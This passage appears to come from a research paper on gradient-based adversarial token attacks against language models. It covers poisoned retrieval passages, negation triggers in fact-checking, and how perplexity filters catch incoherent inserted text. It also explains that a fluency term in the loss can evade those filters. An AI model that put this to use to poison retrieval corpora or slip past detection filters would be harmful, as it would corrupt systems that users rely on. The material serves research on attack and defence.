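Word substitution in BERT is difficult partly because the old and new words may have different numbers of tokens. An attacker who appends tokens to a text, or writes a whole passage, doesn't have to replace any particular word and can use any vocabulary entry, including fragments that mean nothing to a reader. GCG still can't use its swap score to add or remove a token, and the resulting text must produce the same tokens when it is tokenised again. ADAPT can insert tokens, but it takes them from the model's predictions instead of the gradient.

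The attacker often has no label to preserve either. A poisoned passage is new, so nobody has labelled it. A reader would consider a string of unrelated words irrelevant to almost any query, so a retriever that ranks one in the top 20 has clearly made an error. ADAPT's texts have no correct answer. But adding tokens to a labelled text can still change its correct label, as the negation triggers did to claims in the fact-checking attack.

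A search that can use any token usually produces odd text. Cardoso and colleagues describe typical GCG output as a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and subword fragments. The study of retrievers concedes that incoherent passages are easy to detect and filter out, although it doesn't test a filter. The work on reasoning traces rules out appending nonsense because anyone copying the traces could easily spot it and cut it off.

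Measuring perplexity can detect such text, but an average over a long text can hide a short addition. If 200 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and an attacker appends 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 19, which might pass for an unusual writing style. A filter that checks 20 tokens at a time would find the addition easily.

Repetition makes text predictable, so low perplexity doesn't prove that a text is normal. Reasoning traces from DOGe, an earlier protection method, had a perplexity of 1.42, compared with 2.33 for the original traces, but they contained long runs of repeated phrases. A language model rated their quality at 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals.

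To get past a perplexity filter, an attacker can add a fluency term to the loss, like the one GBDA uses to keep its wording natural. This leaves fewer useful token swaps. According to the study of retrievers, passages written under such a constraint would probably be harder to filter but might succeed less often.
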